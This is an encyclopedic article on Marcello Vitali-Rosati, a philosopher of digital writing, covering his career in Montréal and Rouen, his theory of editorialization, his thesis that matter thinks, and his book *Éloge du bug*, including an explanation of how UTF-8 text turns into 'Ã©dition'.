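# Marcello Vitali-Rosati, philosopher of digital writing

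## Education, posts and books

Marcello Vitali-Rosati is a philosopher of digital technology who trained in Italy and France and teaches in the department of French-language literatures at Université de Montréal. His central claim is that digital environments consist of writing. He counts profiles, database entries, lines of code and clicks as writing, and he argues that the formats and software behind them shape what people can think. He has published books in Italian, French and English, and he leads a team that builds and studies publishing software.

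### From Lévinas to the virtual

His first book, in 2003, started from the work of Emmanuel Lévinas, and his second, in 2009, from that of Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Both were twentieth-century French philosophers who worked in phenomenology, which describes how people experience things, before any theory of what those things are. Lévinas wrote about meeting another person, who can never be fully described. Merleau-Ponty wrote about the body as both an object in the world and the means by which we experience it.

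Merleau-Ponty's work connects more obviously to digital questions. In *Beyond the Digital*, the philosopher Floriana Ferro reads his late work as trying to overcome the split between subject and object through the idea of "flesh", an element common to both, and she connects the virtual with that idea. Vitali-Rosati's 2009 book, *Corps et virtuel* ("Body and virtual"), similarly pairs the body with the virtual. He does not treat the virtual as the opposite of the real, so on his view life online need not be a lesser copy of bodily life.

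Marcello Vitali-Rosati studied philosophy and literature and holds a PhD from the University of Pisa and the University of Paris IV-Sorbonne, according to his IGI Global author page, which dates from about 2014. This suggests a joint degree, in which one thesis counts in both countries, but IGI Global doesn't confirm this or give the year of the PhD.

### *Sens public*

Vitali-Rosati entered digital publishing through the journal *Sens public*. In the collective text *Fêter Sens public* (2020), he recalls finding himself "as if by magic" among the journal's people almost fifteen years earlier, in about 2005 or 2006.

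Gérard Wormser founded *Sens public* in 2003, according to its team in *Journals as conversation spaces*, an interview with the Quebec publishing platform Érudit from about 2022. Established journals were then reluctant to take work that crossed disciplines, and universities still looked down on online publication, but Wormser put the journal online from the start. In *[Sens] [Public] Puzzle* (2004), a presentation of the journal, the editors describe a quarterly for the humanities and social sciences that grew out of researchers' difficulty in getting published, with nearly 1,000 pages of text already on its site. *Sens Public*, an undated Eurozine profile, puts its later readership at 50,000 a month.

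Vitali-Rosati developed his own subject in the seminars around the journal. In *Qu'est-ce que l'éditorialisation ?* he writes that he had run one of them with Nicolas Sauret since 2008, on digital writing and editorialization, his term for the processes that produce and structure digital space. He was also the contact for a Sens public seminar in Paris in June 2011. There Denys Chomel, the founder of a training course for internet professions, asked how search engines affect students' thinking when every answer is the same distance from the question.

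The journal has also experimented with ways of publishing. Reviewers and authors annotate the submitted article and answer one another's comments, and the team told Érudit that these exchanges are more fruitful than a reader's report. The journal also insists on open formats and software. A company that owns a format can stop maintaining it and leave users unable to open their files, whereas with open source code, the team argues, someone can always reconstruct a way to read them. That still requires someone with the skill and money to do it, so open source is less of a guarantee than the team suggests. The team also argues that thinking is "intimately connected" to the tools people use to express it, and that private companies have no mandate to look after either. A website redesign that began in 2015 grew into an overhaul of the whole editorial process and led to the creation of the text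 editor Stylo.

Vitali-Rosati was directing the journal, which his Montréal department publishes, by the time of the Érudit interview. It is less clear when he took charge. The *Active members* page of his team, the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, still listed him as editor in chief in 2025, so he probably still holds the post. Arilys Jia, a doctoral student at Université Laval, manages the journal.

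### Montréal

Vitali-Rosati most likely moved to Quebec between the Paris seminar of June 2011 and about 2014, when IGI Global introduced him as an assistant professor of literature and digital culture at Université de Montréal. He was an associate professor when *On Editorialization* appeared in March 2018. A speaker biography for "Anthological Navigations", a symposium his team at the Canada Research Chair on Digital Textualities held in October 2022, lists him as a full professor.

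A literature department might want a philosopher of the digital partly because of the digital humanities, a field in which scholars use computers to study texts, images and archives, and also ask how computers affect those materials. Vitali-Rosati is more interested in the second question. In a 2014 chapter on the "very death of the author", he argued that the idea of an author is neither absolute nor necessary, and that it arose to meet practical needs of print. If he is right, a change of medium could change what an author is, a question that concerns literary scholars as well as engineers.

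His team at the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities had a similar problem defining a literary work for its Directory of Digital Writings, a catalogue of online literature. The team had to decide what to list when a writer publishes on a personal website. Arnaud Maïsetti's site had 2,007 pages and *Le Tiers Livre* more than 4,000. Listing every page was impossible, and picking a hundred would have been arbitrary. Separate projects within a site seemed closer to the usual idea of a work, but writers keep remodelling their sites and the projects are hard to isolate. The team settled on a rule based on the reader's experience. A single work is everything on a platform that has the same menus and consistent graphics and lets the reader return to the home page from any page. Cécile Portier's *Petite Racine* is therefore one work, and two of her projects that the site links to are separate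 works because they have their own environments. The rule is workable, but the team concedes that it profoundly changes the notion of a work, since the works it identifies are neither homogeneous nor stable.

In spring 2014 Vitali-Rosati and Michael Sinatra launched Parcours numériques, a book series they direct at the Presses de l'Université de Montréal. The series includes their handbook of digital publishing, *Manuel des pratiques de l'édition numérique*. Sinatra, an Oxford-trained scholar of Romanticism, founded one of the first open-access electronic journals, *Romanticism on the Net*, in 1996.

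### The Canada Research Chair

A Canada Research Chair is a federally funded research post at a Canadian university. The government set up the program in 2000 and spends about $311 million a year on it, according to McGill Reporter's *Fifteen new or renewed Canada Research Chairs awarded to McGill*. The Government of Canada's grant record *Canada Research Chairs* gives the program's official aim as helping universities attract and retain leading researchers. The chairs come in two tiers, and the second is for scholars earlier in their careers. The Government of Canada's *Chaire de recherche du Canada sur les nouveaux environnements numériques* records a five-year, $500,000 Tier 2 chair in a neighbouring field, which Jonathan Roberge took up in December 2017.

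Vitali-Rosati's Canada Research Chair in Digital Textualities existed by March 2017, when its *Job offer* (2017) advertised for a postdoctoral fellow. In *What is the CRC in Digital Textualities?*, the chair said it aimed to offer "a new reading and a new understanding" of the writing that now makes up the world. In practice, much of its work concerned scholarly publishing. One project, Journal 2.0, brought together the French-language platforms Érudit and OpenEdition, the French research infrastructure Huma-Num and a group of humanities journals to work out what a journal is for once it has moved online and how its editors should work.

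Whether he still holds the chair is unclear, and sources from 2026 conflict:

- In January 2026 the organisers of a study day on ancient texts introduced him, in Antiqui.TXTes' *Table ronde 2*, as a professor in Montréal and as holder of a chair at Rouen. They did not mention the Canadian one.
- In July 2026 a call for doctoral candidates, Université de Caen Normandie's *Appel a candidature*, gave him the title of Canada Research Chair holder.
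- His team's website has changed its name. In May 2025 it still presented the Canada Research Chair on Digital Textualities. Before the end of that year the same introductory paragraph, almost word for word, presented the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, although the staff page under the new name still called him the chairholder. The site kept the new name in 2026, and some older project descriptions on it still mention the chair.

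The new name is probably the best evidence, because his own team chose it, whereas an old biography can easily stay on a staff page or be copied into a thesis notice. The timing also fits, since his rank in 2017 suggests a Tier 2 chair, which can be renewed only once, for a maximum of ten years. A chair already running in March 2017 would have been at or near that limit by 2026. So the chair has most likely ended, perhaps in 2025, though this is inferred from the name change and the term limit.

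### The chair at Rouen

By then he also had a post in France. The Normandy region funds "chairs of excellence" to bring promising researchers to its universities. They come with money for a team and an external evaluation overseen by the French national research agency. In spring 2024, he and Tony Gheeraert, a professor of French literature who directs the university presses of Rouen and Le Havre, started a chair in digital publishing at Rouen. Université de Rouen Normandie's *Chaire d'excellence, un boost pour la recherche*, from May 2025, lists two postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students and two engineers on the team, besides the holder and the coordinator. Such chairs last three years on average, but this one runs from 2024 to 2028, according to the university's *Fiche recrutement*. Its full title includes the phrase "a new digital infrastructure for scholarly publishing".

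The purpose is partly philosophical. Vitali-Rosati told the university that his team studies code and digital publishing to understand how these technologies embody a view of the world, and that choices of support, format, algorithm or protocol are not neutral and help to produce meaning. He also wants to rethink the value of institutional publishers. In his view their role has almost disappeared with the digital, and scholarship has lost a mediator that kept editions stable. (Gheeraert directs such a publisher, so the chair's partner has a stake in that diagnosis.)

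Université de Rouen Normandie sought an assistant engineer to check spelling and typography, help define a data model, mark up texts in formats such as XML-TEI (a standard for encoding the structure of a text) and put them online. The results are tested at the press, and the partnership has produced two book series, one of criticism and one of essays. The team also trains students in Rouen's master's programme in digital humanities.

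The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Inauguration Day of the Chair of Excellence in Digital Publishing* lists the programme for the opening on 23 October 2024. The talks covered a range of projects around the chair. Florence Naugrette spoke on the correspondence of Juliette Drouet, Sylvain Ledda on a website about the poet Alfred de Musset, and Joann Élart on a search engine for musicology. Vitali-Rosati closed the afternoon with a lecture titled "C'est la matière qui pense" ("It is matter that thinks").

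The region says it hopes the holders of these chairs will stay permanently. In 2026 the organisers in Paris and the university in Caen both still described Vitali-Rosati as a professor in Montréal, but his ties to Normandy have grown. The July notice from Université de Caen Normandie is for a three-year thesis that he supervises with Laure Himy-Pieri, due to start in November 2026. The thesis is about how bibliographies and reference systems, on paper and on screen, shape a discipline's memory and even the boundaries between disciplines.

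### Main books

The publishers and years of the first four books below come from IGI Global. The e-book platform Torrossa lists the second under 2010.

- *Riflessione e trascendenza* (ETS, 2003): reflection and transcendence, with Lévinas as the starting point.
- *Corps et virtuel* (L'Harmattan, 2009): the body and the virtual, with Merleau-Ponty as the starting point.
- *S'orienter dans le virtuel* (Hermann, 2012): what the virtual is, and how to find one's bearings in it.
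- *Égarements* (Hermann, 2014): love, death and digital identities.
- *On Editorialization* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2018): how digital space gets its structure, and who has authority in it. He rejects the idea that the web has done away with hierarchy.
- *Éloge du bug* (Zones, 2024): an essay against the demand that technology should simply work. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Publication of the essay Éloge du bug* (2024) announced it for 7 May, on paper and online. Estelle Debouy, in *Elogio del bug*, a review in Spanish, found such a theme surprising from a professor of "literature and digital culture".
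- *C'est la matière qui pense* (2025): it shares its title with the Rouen lecture, whose subject was texts, publishing, formats and "the production of the human".

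## Digital writing and editorialization

Vitali-Rosati's claim that digital environments consist of writing depends on his earlier claim that what happens in them is real. He first argued for this reality through the word "virtual". His later theory of editorialization keeps much of that earlier account, in which a process produces things and then continues.

### The virtual

People usually call something virtual to mean that it isn't quite real. In *La virtualité d'Internet* (2009), Vitali-Rosati traces that use to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who in 1985 applied the word to experiences that a machine delivers to all the senses. Lanier probably meant little more by it than "fictitious". The philosophical term goes back to Aristotle's *dunaton*, which medieval translators sometimes rendered as *virtualis*. A house, for example, exists virtually through an architect's power to build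 it before anyone lays a brick. The theologian Thomas Aquinas held that creation exists virtually in God, and more perfectly there than in matter. Medieval philosophers thought that a perfect thing had to be real, so the virtual could hardly be less real. In the twentieth century, Gilles Deleuze explicitly concluded that the opposite of the virtual is the actual.

In *S'orienter dans le virtuel* (2012), Vitali-Rosati describes the virtual as a real force that pushes towards the actual. *L'internet est-il virtuel ?*, Treleani's (2013) review of the book, retells its main example. Before the *Mona Lisa* existed, it was possible that Leonardo would paint it or that he wouldn't. The virtual is Leonardo's skill, imagination and wish to make a picture, which explain why he painted it. The two possibilities alone don't explain this. The same skill could have produced many other paintings.

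Vitali-Rosati argues that the virtual seems unreal because we can only think about a moving reality by stopping it, as a photograph does. We then mistake the photograph for the reality and lose sight of the force that was moving things.

Vitali-Rosati applies these ideas to the web through hypertext, pages that readers move between by links. A reader can skip from page one of a book to page four, but page two still follows page one. On the web, the reader creates a different order each time, and the hypertext remains available for others. This fits his definition, but a dictionary with cross-references seems to fit it too. That is awkward because he had criticised the media philosopher Pierre Lévy for missing what is particular to new technology; Lévy counted even the wheel as a "virtualization" of space.

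The book's political part is easier to apply. The virtual opens some possibilities and closes others. Anyone can put a page on the web, but only large organisations such as Google can make it visible. The internet therefore gives people more freedom and also puts them under more control.

### Screens as places

If the virtual is real, a screen should be more than a surface that shows pictures of real things. In *Pour une multiplicité d'écrans*, an essay he wrote after the COVID-19 lockdowns, Vitali-Rosati contrasts two ways of understanding screens. One is the "mimetic" view, which holds that a screen imitates reality and that an imitation is worth less than the original. He traces this view to Plato's *Republic* and also finds it in Jean Baudrillard's and Karl Popper's attacks on television and in present-day talk of "screen time".

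He thinks the mimetic view fails for digital screens because people act through them. He relies on the media theorist Alexander Galloway for this argument. A cinema spectator watches without being seen, whereas a computer user is always visible to the system. The world now surrounds the user instead of being in front of them. During the lockdowns, a video call was often the only meeting people could have, rather than an image of one.

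This is convincing for meetings, purchases and job applications. It is less convincing for a doctored photograph, which still represents something, but falsely. He also overstates the case when he writes that the idea of screen time should have looked outdated for at least twenty years. A parent can worry about lost sleep without believing that screens are unreal.

If screens are places, they shape what people do in them, as rooms do, so Vitali-Rosati doesn't conclude that they are harmless. In a lecture hall, every seat faces the professor, which strengthens the professor's authority, while tables in a circle make for a different kind of class. By the same reasoning, the video-call programs Zoom and Jitsi are different rooms, and there is no single "digital" to be for or against.

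### Writing that acts

These digital places are writing because people and machines build them out of inscriptions that have practical effects. In *Pour une théorie de l’éditorialisation* (2020), Vitali-Rosati compares a printed timetable for the Paris metro with an app. Travellers who read the timetable have to buy their ticket elsewhere, while the app sells them one, and an algorithm could conceivably use those sales to decide how many trains to run. Similarly, a TripAdvisor review describes a restaurant and also moves it up or down the listings, which he compares to moving the restaurant along its street.

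Vitali-Rosati would say that a restaurant's position on TripAdvisor is part of what the restaurant is, just as its address, owners and menu are, even if a review changes nothing in the kitchen. This is plausible for a business, which closes if customers can't find it, but it would be harder to defend for a mountain.

### Defining editorialization

Brigitte Guyot, Bruno Bachimont and Manuel Zacklad used the word "editorialization" before Vitali-Rosati, and more narrowly, in writing about documents and information. Guyot applied it in 2004 to whatever mediates between information and its users. In a 2007 chapter on multimedia indexing (the labelling of images, sound and video), Bachimont used it to describe where indexing was heading. Zacklad used it the same year for the editor's role in producing a document.

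Vitali-Rosati's first definition of editorialization covered the technical systems, structures and practices that let people produce and organise content on the web. He gives the example of a French government site about bird flu. Experts choose the texts, draw the graphs and design the pages, which is content curation. Users then comment, other sites copy passages and search engines rank the pages. Editorialization includes both the experts' curation and everything that happens afterwards.

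By 2016 Vitali-Rosati had widened his definition of editorialization to the interactions between people's actions and a digital environment that produce and structure digital space. In the 2020 article he found even this too centred on humans, because it seemed to put people on one side and machines on the other. He redefined editorialization as the set of dynamics that make up digital space and so allow meaning to emerge. These dynamics come from many different forces and actions, and people, communities, algorithms and platforms become identifiable only afterwards, as results of these dynamics.

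He gives editorialization five properties:

- It is a process with no clear beginning or end, so nobody can cleanly isolate a single act of it.
- It is performative, which here means that it makes its own rules as it goes. Nobody planned the Twitter hashtag, and it became a norm.
- It is ontological: it produces reality, where a description would only represent it.
- It is multiple. Many acts of editorialization produce reality, so reality itself must be multiple.
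- It is collective, and the collective includes more than humans.

Vitali-Rosati considers even Google collective, though it seems to impose its order on everyone. He argues that a search engine nobody used would structure nothing, that Google has to keep adapting its algorithm to users' habits, and that its ranking method borrowed from academics the idea of counting citations. He adds that collective doesn't mean common, since users help to make Google and Facebook what they are but the companies own the data.

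Vitali-Rosati is less persuasive about rules. He says it is very easy to get around a platform's scheme, citing the hashtag as evidence. A few pages later he writes that Facebook decides what users have to say about themselves, how they say it and to whom. Both things happen, but given Facebook's control, "very easy" seems too strong.

### Authors and authority

On this theory authors, publishers and readers don't exist first and then produce content. They are products of the process. This goes further than his 2014 argument that print created the need for authors. In practical terms, the editors of an online journal correct an article, mark it up and publish it, and then lose much of their control over it. A place at the top of Google's results now does what a mention on a journal's cover used to do. (He concedes that print publishers never controlled bookshop windows either, so the difference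 is one of degree.)

He had already discussed authority with Éric Méchoulan, who has argued that ideas come from material conditions, in emails that began in 2015. In *L'espace numérique* (Méchoulan and Vitali-Rosati, 2018), Vitali-Rosati borrows Hannah Arendt's idea that authority inspires trust without force or argument. Google has authority in this sense, since hardly anyone knows how its ranking works or has read its terms of use. He thinks the trust comes from the space. A child accepts that parents are right at home and the teacher is right at school. Google helps set the norms of the web and then gives the answers that best fit those norms, so its results look right.

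This explains why people trust whichever search engine dominates. It doesn't explain how Google came to dominate in the first place.

The 2020 article ends by calling on people to take collective responsibility for digital space and to acquire enough digital literacy not to become puppets. But if persons are after-effects of the process, it isn't obvious who is supposed to respond. Vitali-Rosati takes comfort in the fact that the process is too complex for a few powerful actors to control. This is a reason for hope, but it doesn't settle who should act.

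### Does the concept still explain anything?

One of Vitali-Rosati's intermediate definitions of editorialization included every social practice through which people understand, organise and produce the world. He admitted that it was hard to think of anything this definition left out, and that the concept risked becoming useless. He therefore limited it to actions in connected digital environments.

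The remedy works for the 2016 definition but less well for the 2020 one, because Vitali-Rosati also holds that digital space is now our main living space, a mixture of online environments and the rest of the world. He even describes editorialization as the material conditions under which a world emerges. This more or less removes the limit, and he doesn't return to the problem after revising the definition.

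Vitali-Rosati does answer a related complaint from Zacklad, who thinks that a study of communication gains nothing by treating people as nodes of the same kind as technical objects. He agrees about communication but says philosophy has a different aim, which is to ask what a "subject" is at all. This distinction is fair, and it suggests that the explanatory value lies in the narrow definition, which gives the makers of the bird flu site a reason to look beyond their own pages, at rankings and reuse. The broad definition adds a thesis about what exists, which needs its own argument.

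### Prehuman thought

His argument in *Pour une pensée préhumaine* (2021) starts from an old puzzle about whether the sea is still there, and still blue and salty, when nobody is looking. A realist says yes but can't prove it, since checking means looking again. The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux uses "correlationism" for the opposite view, that we have access only to the relation between thought and being, never to either alone. Correlationism has trouble with statements about the time before humans. When geologists say that the Cretaceous period ran from about 145 to 66 million years ago, they mean that it really did, not that it does so for us now. Correlationism also makes it hard to answer people who deny historical facts, because it risks making reality a construction.

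Vitali-Rosati agrees with correlationism that there is no world without some access to it, and that this access has to be embodied in something concrete, but he denies that it has to be embodied in a human. Access to the world, which he calls "mediation", would then be part of the world from the start, and humans would emerge from it later. This is what he means by prehuman thought.

Meillassoux had already attacked a version of this idea. He argued that making the relation between thought and being eternal means inventing a witness who was present before us, such as God. We know of this relation only in humans, he argued, and we can't step outside ourselves to look for it elsewhere. Vitali-Rosati replies that "we humans think the world" is also a dogma, since it takes for granted what an individual, a human and a thought are. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that a thought comes when it wants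 to, not when I want it to. For Nietzsche, something thinks, and calling it "I" is only a supposition.

This reply shows at most that both sides assume something, and it gives no reason to prefer his assumption. Citing Nietzsche is also awkward for him, because Nietzsche goes on to warn in the same passage that even "something thinks" claims too much.

The second half of the reply is stronger. Vitali-Rosati says his mediations are material, so we can point to them. His first example is his colleague Michael Sinatra, whom search results, profiles and clicks continually define as a professor, the director of a research centre and the namesake of a singer. In this sense, digital environments "think" Sinatra, even when nobody is looking.

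Vitali-Rosati responds to the objection that those environments may only extend human thinking, because people built them. He argues that this presupposes a fixed human nature, whereas humans themselves result from interactions that include technology. Because computers came long after humans, he uses rock as an earlier example. Layers of rock recorded the Cretaceous before anyone could read them, and geologists have access to the period through that record. He concludes that the sea just is the many material ways of accessing it, and that its blueness belongs to it as much as its salt does.

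### Publishing as theory

*C'est la matière qui pense* (2025) applies this argument to publishing. PURH (2025), the university press of Rouen and Le Havre, summarizes the book's thesis in its autumn catalogue as the claim that thought emanates from matter and is not a product of the human mind. Meaning comes from interactions between materials, formats, tools and editorial practices. Publishing is therefore a form of theory, not just a way of delivering other people's theories. It also follows that the "little hands", the people who do the detailed and often unnoticed work on a text, help to produce knowledge, though a reader could accept this without accepting that matter thinks.

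His team's tools put some of this into practice. Stylo is a text editor for scholarly articles. Authors write in a plain notation that marks headings, quotations and notes, keep the bibliography and metadata separate, and export the result for the web, print or a journal platform. They have to decide whether a line is a heading, whereas in an ordinary word processor they can just make it large and bold. Le Pressoir is a tool for the later work of making books. PURH uses it for the series in which *C'est la matière qui pense* appeared, as a 90-page paperback with an enriched online version. His Montréal chair developed Le Pressoir, so the people who theorise about publishing can change the tool that shapes their books.

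### One epigram

The team's online edition of the *Greek Anthology* gives a more detailed test. In epigram 6.13, a few lines attributed to Leonidas of Tarentum, three brothers dedicate their nets to the god Pan and ask for good hunting. Pigres hunts birds in the air, Damis wild beasts in the woods and Cleitor sea creatures on the shore. Several other epigrams rework the poem, and the team hopes to detect such variations by algorithm. Most readers would call the Greek poem the text and a French version a translation of it.

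*L’épopée numérique de l’Anthologie grecque* (Vitali-Rosati, Mellet and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform's first data model, which worked differently. That model centred on the epigram as an abstract entity with no text of its own. Every version attached to the epigram had equal standing, so a teenager's Italian translation counted as the text just as much as a scholarly edition of the Greek did. (Nearly 90 pupils from two Italian schools worked on the edition.) The team chose this model because it wanted to follow the *Anthology*'s recurring themes, not to establish one true text as a conventional critical edition does.

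Other decisions were accidental. The model had no field for the edition a text came from. A script imported the Greek from W. R. Paton's edition, but an editor who added a translation had no dedicated place to record whether it was Paton's or new. The team worked around this by inventing extra "languages" that stood for editions, and then added a free-text field, which filled up with duplicates. The new model records a version's source using a separate table for editions.

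The epigram's number also caused trouble. The old model stored "Greek Anthology 6.13" as a single title. The new one splits it into a work, a book and a fragment, which suits 6.13 but not 7.2b, so the team had to add a "subfragment". The number forms part of the epigram's permanent web address, which Heidelberg's university library uses to link its images of the manuscript to the right poem. The database could record who had created an epigram's entry, but it needed extra tables to record who had made the interpretive choice to attach a given thematic keyword.

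Vitali-Rosati and colleagues conclude that technique is thought and that thought is always technical. The case does show that building the database changed the team's ideas. Its members had to work out what they meant by an edition, or by the identity of an epigram, because the software required precise definitions.

But the same facts also fit a more modest reading, in which formats constrain people, and people sometimes learn from them, but the people do the thinking. A poet who needs a rhyme may find an idea she would otherwise have missed, and few of us would say that the rhyme thought of it. Here, the team noticed that 7.2b didn't fit and changed the model to suit its purposes.

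Vitali-Rosati would reply that this reading assumes thinkers exist before they meet their constraints. In the *Anthology* article, he and his co-authors say that people, techniques and texts all emerge from the same set of circumstances. That is consistent, but it makes the thesis very hard to test, because he can redescribe any case of people overruling a format as one more material process. The thesis also depends heavily on the meaning of "thought". In *Pour une pensée préhumaine*, Vitali-Rosati uses the word for anything with the basic structure of a folding or reflection of being, and a layer of rock may well qualify. If thinking involves understanding or judging, neither the rock nor the database gives any evidence of it. Neither article offers a test to distinguish matter that thinks from matter that only constrains thinkers. Epigram 6.13 gives good support to the weaker claim that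 a format helps determine what people can record and therefore what they can ask, and this claim doesn't depend on the stronger one.

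## Éloge du bug and the case against technology that simply works

People rarely notice formats, even if formats help determine what they can write and ask. In *Éloge du bug* ("In praise of the bug"), Vitali-Rosati blames this on tools that run too smoothly. His first sentence is "I don't have a smartphone", and each chapter starts from a story. Debouy, who reviews the book chapter by chapter, says this gives it something of the manner of a philosophical tale.

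### Kafka and the functional imperative

The first story is Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect and worries about having missed his train to work. His firm's chief clerk is at the door the same morning. Vitali-Rosati uses Gregor's disastrous day to question the demand for efficiency, which he calls the functional imperative. He is also punning, since "bug" in English can mean an insect. High Theory's *Bug* (2024), a podcast episode with him, explains that engineers used the word for mechanical failures before there were computers, and that the insect sense comes from an older one, a frightening ghost.

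His example of the imperative is a smartphone advertisement with the promise "It just works". He thinks the digital shift has largely meant handing political, ethical, cultural and social choices to private companies, which quickly had "functional solutions" for almost everything. The chapter's cases include electronic communication, Word and Zoom, and the management of work and of health data. He argues that in each case people gained efficiency but gave up something, such as intellectual freedom or the right to access data.

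The argument depends on what "works" means. A tool works when it does what it is for, so somebody has to decide what it is for. A hospital's record system might work well for billing but badly for a patient who wants a copy of her file. A company that says the system just works has decided what the system is for without asking the patient.

### Aladdin and digital literacy

In the second chapter, Vitali-Rosati explains why people accepted this so easily by comparing the big technology companies' tools to Aladdin's lamp. The tools are simple and intuitive and seem ready to grant any wish, so users have little reason to ask how they work or what view of the world went into them. He argues that to be free, users must be able to understand and choose their digital environment and to state their own needs critically, which he calls digital literacy.

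Stating one's needs is probably the hardest part. Someone who has to write an article opens Word and sees options for fonts and margins. She may never ask whether she needs a page layout or a text with its headings and references marked, as in Stylo. A course in using Word better wouldn't raise that question. A workshop his team held in autumn 2024, "Python and its philosophy", suggests what he would teach instead. According to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, it covered the basics of the programming language and its "ontological presuppositions", roughly the assumptions about what exists that are built into the language.

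French scholars had attacked this kind of advertising before. *Faire compter les machines* recounts that they devised the concept of the "architext" about twenty years earlier to criticize the rhetoric of interactivity and draw attention to the layers of text that allow other text to appear on a screen. *Éloge du bug* addresses the more practical problem of what would make an ordinary user look at those layers.

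### The rhetoric of immateriality

In the third chapter, Vitali-Rosati attacks the "rhetoric of immateriality", the habit of talking about digital technology as though it had no physical substance. "The cloud", for instance, is other people's computers. He argues that freedom also requires people to take back the material side of their technology, which is hard in a culture that has looked down on matter since Plato. According to the publisher's blurb, reproduced by the bookseller Le Grand J, the promise to free us from every material task ends up binding us to a handful of platforms.

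The chapter's story is presumably Sergio Leone's *Once Upon a Time in the West*, since Debouy lists it third. It would suit the theme, because in the film a rail baron's gunman murders a family whose land the railway will need.

Tony Gheeraert, who started the Rouen chair with Vitali-Rosati, has since made a related complaint about AI. In *Gemini m'a menti* (2026), he argues that talk of large profits at low cost hides AI's material foundations. He describes the data, models and infrastructure behind current systems as "dead labour", Marx's term for past work stored up in things such as machines.

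### Socrates and the bug

The fourth chapter opens with an episode in which "Socrates breaks down". This is probably the scene near the start of Plato's *Symposium* where Socrates, on his way to a dinner, stops in a neighbour's porch and stands there while the other guests begin without him. Vitali-Rosati compares the bug to Socrates' *daimon*, an inner voice that, in Plato's *Apology*, only ever holds him back and never tells him what to do. A bug also interrupts, giving the user a reason to look at the tool and perhaps to question the task. Martin Heidegger similarly argued in 1927 that a carpenter notices a hammer as an object only when it breaks.

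The comparison is also weak because the *daimon* stopped Socrates when he was about to make a mistake, whereas a bug can stop someone who is doing the right thing with the right tool. Many people respond to a crash by restarting the machine or replacing it, and if they replace it, the bug has helped to sell a smoother product. Debouy writes that bugs awaken our technical curiosity, but how often they do so is an empirical question, and I would guess it depends mostly on what the user already knows.

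Meunier, Ricci and colleagues (2019), in *Les glitchs, ces moments où les algorithmes tremblent*, also treat malfunctions as useful to critics. They use glitches to show the situations in which people encounter algorithms, not to explain how the algorithms work. This aim is less ambitious but more realistic for commercial software, since a fault in a closed program rarely shows the user any of its code.

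### How "édition" becomes "Ã©dition"

The chapter's best example is a browser displaying "Ã©dition" instead of "édition", a fault that most readers of French will have seen.

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is the table that assigns a number to each character. ASCII, an American standard from 1963, has 128 codes. They cover the unaccented letters, the digits, basic punctuation and some control signals, but not é. A byte, the usual unit of storage, can hold 256 values, so later encodings used the remaining 128 for other characters. In Latin-1, made for Western European languages, é is 233, Ã is 195 and © is 169.

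UTF-8, now the usual encoding on the web, can represent nearly all the world's scripts. It keeps the ASCII characters as single bytes and uses two to four bytes for everything else. The letter é still has the number 233, which is 11101001 in binary. UTF-8 pads this to eleven digits, splits them into 00011 and 101001, and puts 110 before the first group and 10 before the second. The resulting bytes are 11000011 and 10101001, or C3 and A9 in hexadecimal and 195 and 169 in decimal. A program that wrongly reads them as Latin-1 therefore displays two characters, Ã and ©.

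| Stored bytes | Read as UTF-8 | Read as Latin-1 |
|---|---|---|
| C3 A9 | é | Ã© |
| 64 | d | d |
| 69 | i | i |

The rest of the word survives because both encodings encode unaccented letters the same way ASCII does. This makes it a good example for Vitali-Rosati, who takes it to reveal that English is the dominant language of digital environments. A programmer who tests software only on plain English text can mix up the two encodings for years without noticing, while French speakers find the mistake at the first accented letter.

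The same thing happens in Italian. In a copy of an essay from the magazine Doppiozero, "può" appears as "puÃ²" and "è" as "Ã¨". The curly apostrophes are garbled too, which can also happen in English text. The essay is partly about flaws in online representations of the world, such as a GPS that takes drivers to the wrong place.

The history is a little less damning than the example suggests. ASCII alone couldn't produce "Ã©", because it has neither character. The fault comes from confusing two encodings that both include é. UTF-8's designers gave ASCII its privileged place partly so that existing files and programs would keep working. That preserves an American decision from the 1960s, but it also helped everyone move to an encoding that includes their own language.

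The example also shows that bugs are instructive only to users with some digital literacy. "Ã©" looks like rubbish to anyone who has never heard of encodings. Half an hour's explanation makes it a lesson in the history of computing, but the user has to get that explanation elsewhere, so Vitali-Rosati can't rely on bugs to produce that literacy.

### Epicurus against Ford

A tool doesn't have to break to make people learn. Anyone who installs Linux, the free operating system, has to find out what a "distribution" is, because Linux comes in many versions that different groups put together. Vitali-Rosati thinks freedom means depending as little as possible on large companies' technologies, and the last chapter explains how to do this.

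Vitali-Rosati opposes Henry Ford, whose *My Life and Work* is the source of the story. He reads Ford as believing that people become free by depending on machines. Vitali-Rosati prefers to follow Epicurus, who taught in a garden at Athens, and to cultivate a "digital garden". He argues that since people increasingly live in digital space, they should arrange it as they do their homes, choosing connections, devices, applications and platforms that fit their needs and their view of the world. Free software helps because it shows people that there are many models to choose from, some more complex than others, and that they can change them.

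Epicurus suits the book's idea of literacy quite well. He told his followers to work out which of their desires were necessary and which were empty, which is close to asking users to state their needs critically. He is a less obvious guide to power, because he also advised people to stay out of politics, and tending a garden doesn't change the rest of the city. Vitali-Rosati wants his garden to be collective, which helps, but Linux users are still a small part of the public.

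### Slick language

Debouy's account of the book doesn't mention AI, but Vitali-Rosati criticised language models along similar lines in a Université de Montréal press release (2024), four months after the book came out. He objected to their "slickness" and said they are designed mainly for utility, to suit a worldview built on function and productivity. They produce text that passes statistical tests of coherence and relevance, which tends to make it homogeneous. In his view, literature involves looking for "points of friction", and the ability to find them distinguishes a text of literary merit from a less interesting one.

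Vitali-Rosati admires writers who push the models until they fail. The French poet and playwright Milène Tournier asked ChatGPT for 27 definitions of *muraille de Chine* (the Great Wall of China, or any Chinese wall), then had it shorten them again and again until only "wall" was left. He thinks this exposes the limits of the algorithm and of language. It is close to producing a bug on purpose, although ChatGPT seems to have done exactly what she asked.

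In the same release he said he didn't think language models would "have a real impact on literature". He sees them as an extension of pastiche, plagiarism and retelling, and he expects them to change writing no more than other writing tools do. Flaubert couldn't write unless his quills were trimmed the way he wanted, and Paul Valéry worked from colour-coded cards. Vitali-Rosati thinks Microsoft Word has a deeper effect, because writers who once chose their own notebooks and ink now all work in the same environment. He says this conditions their writing in "unfortunate ways".

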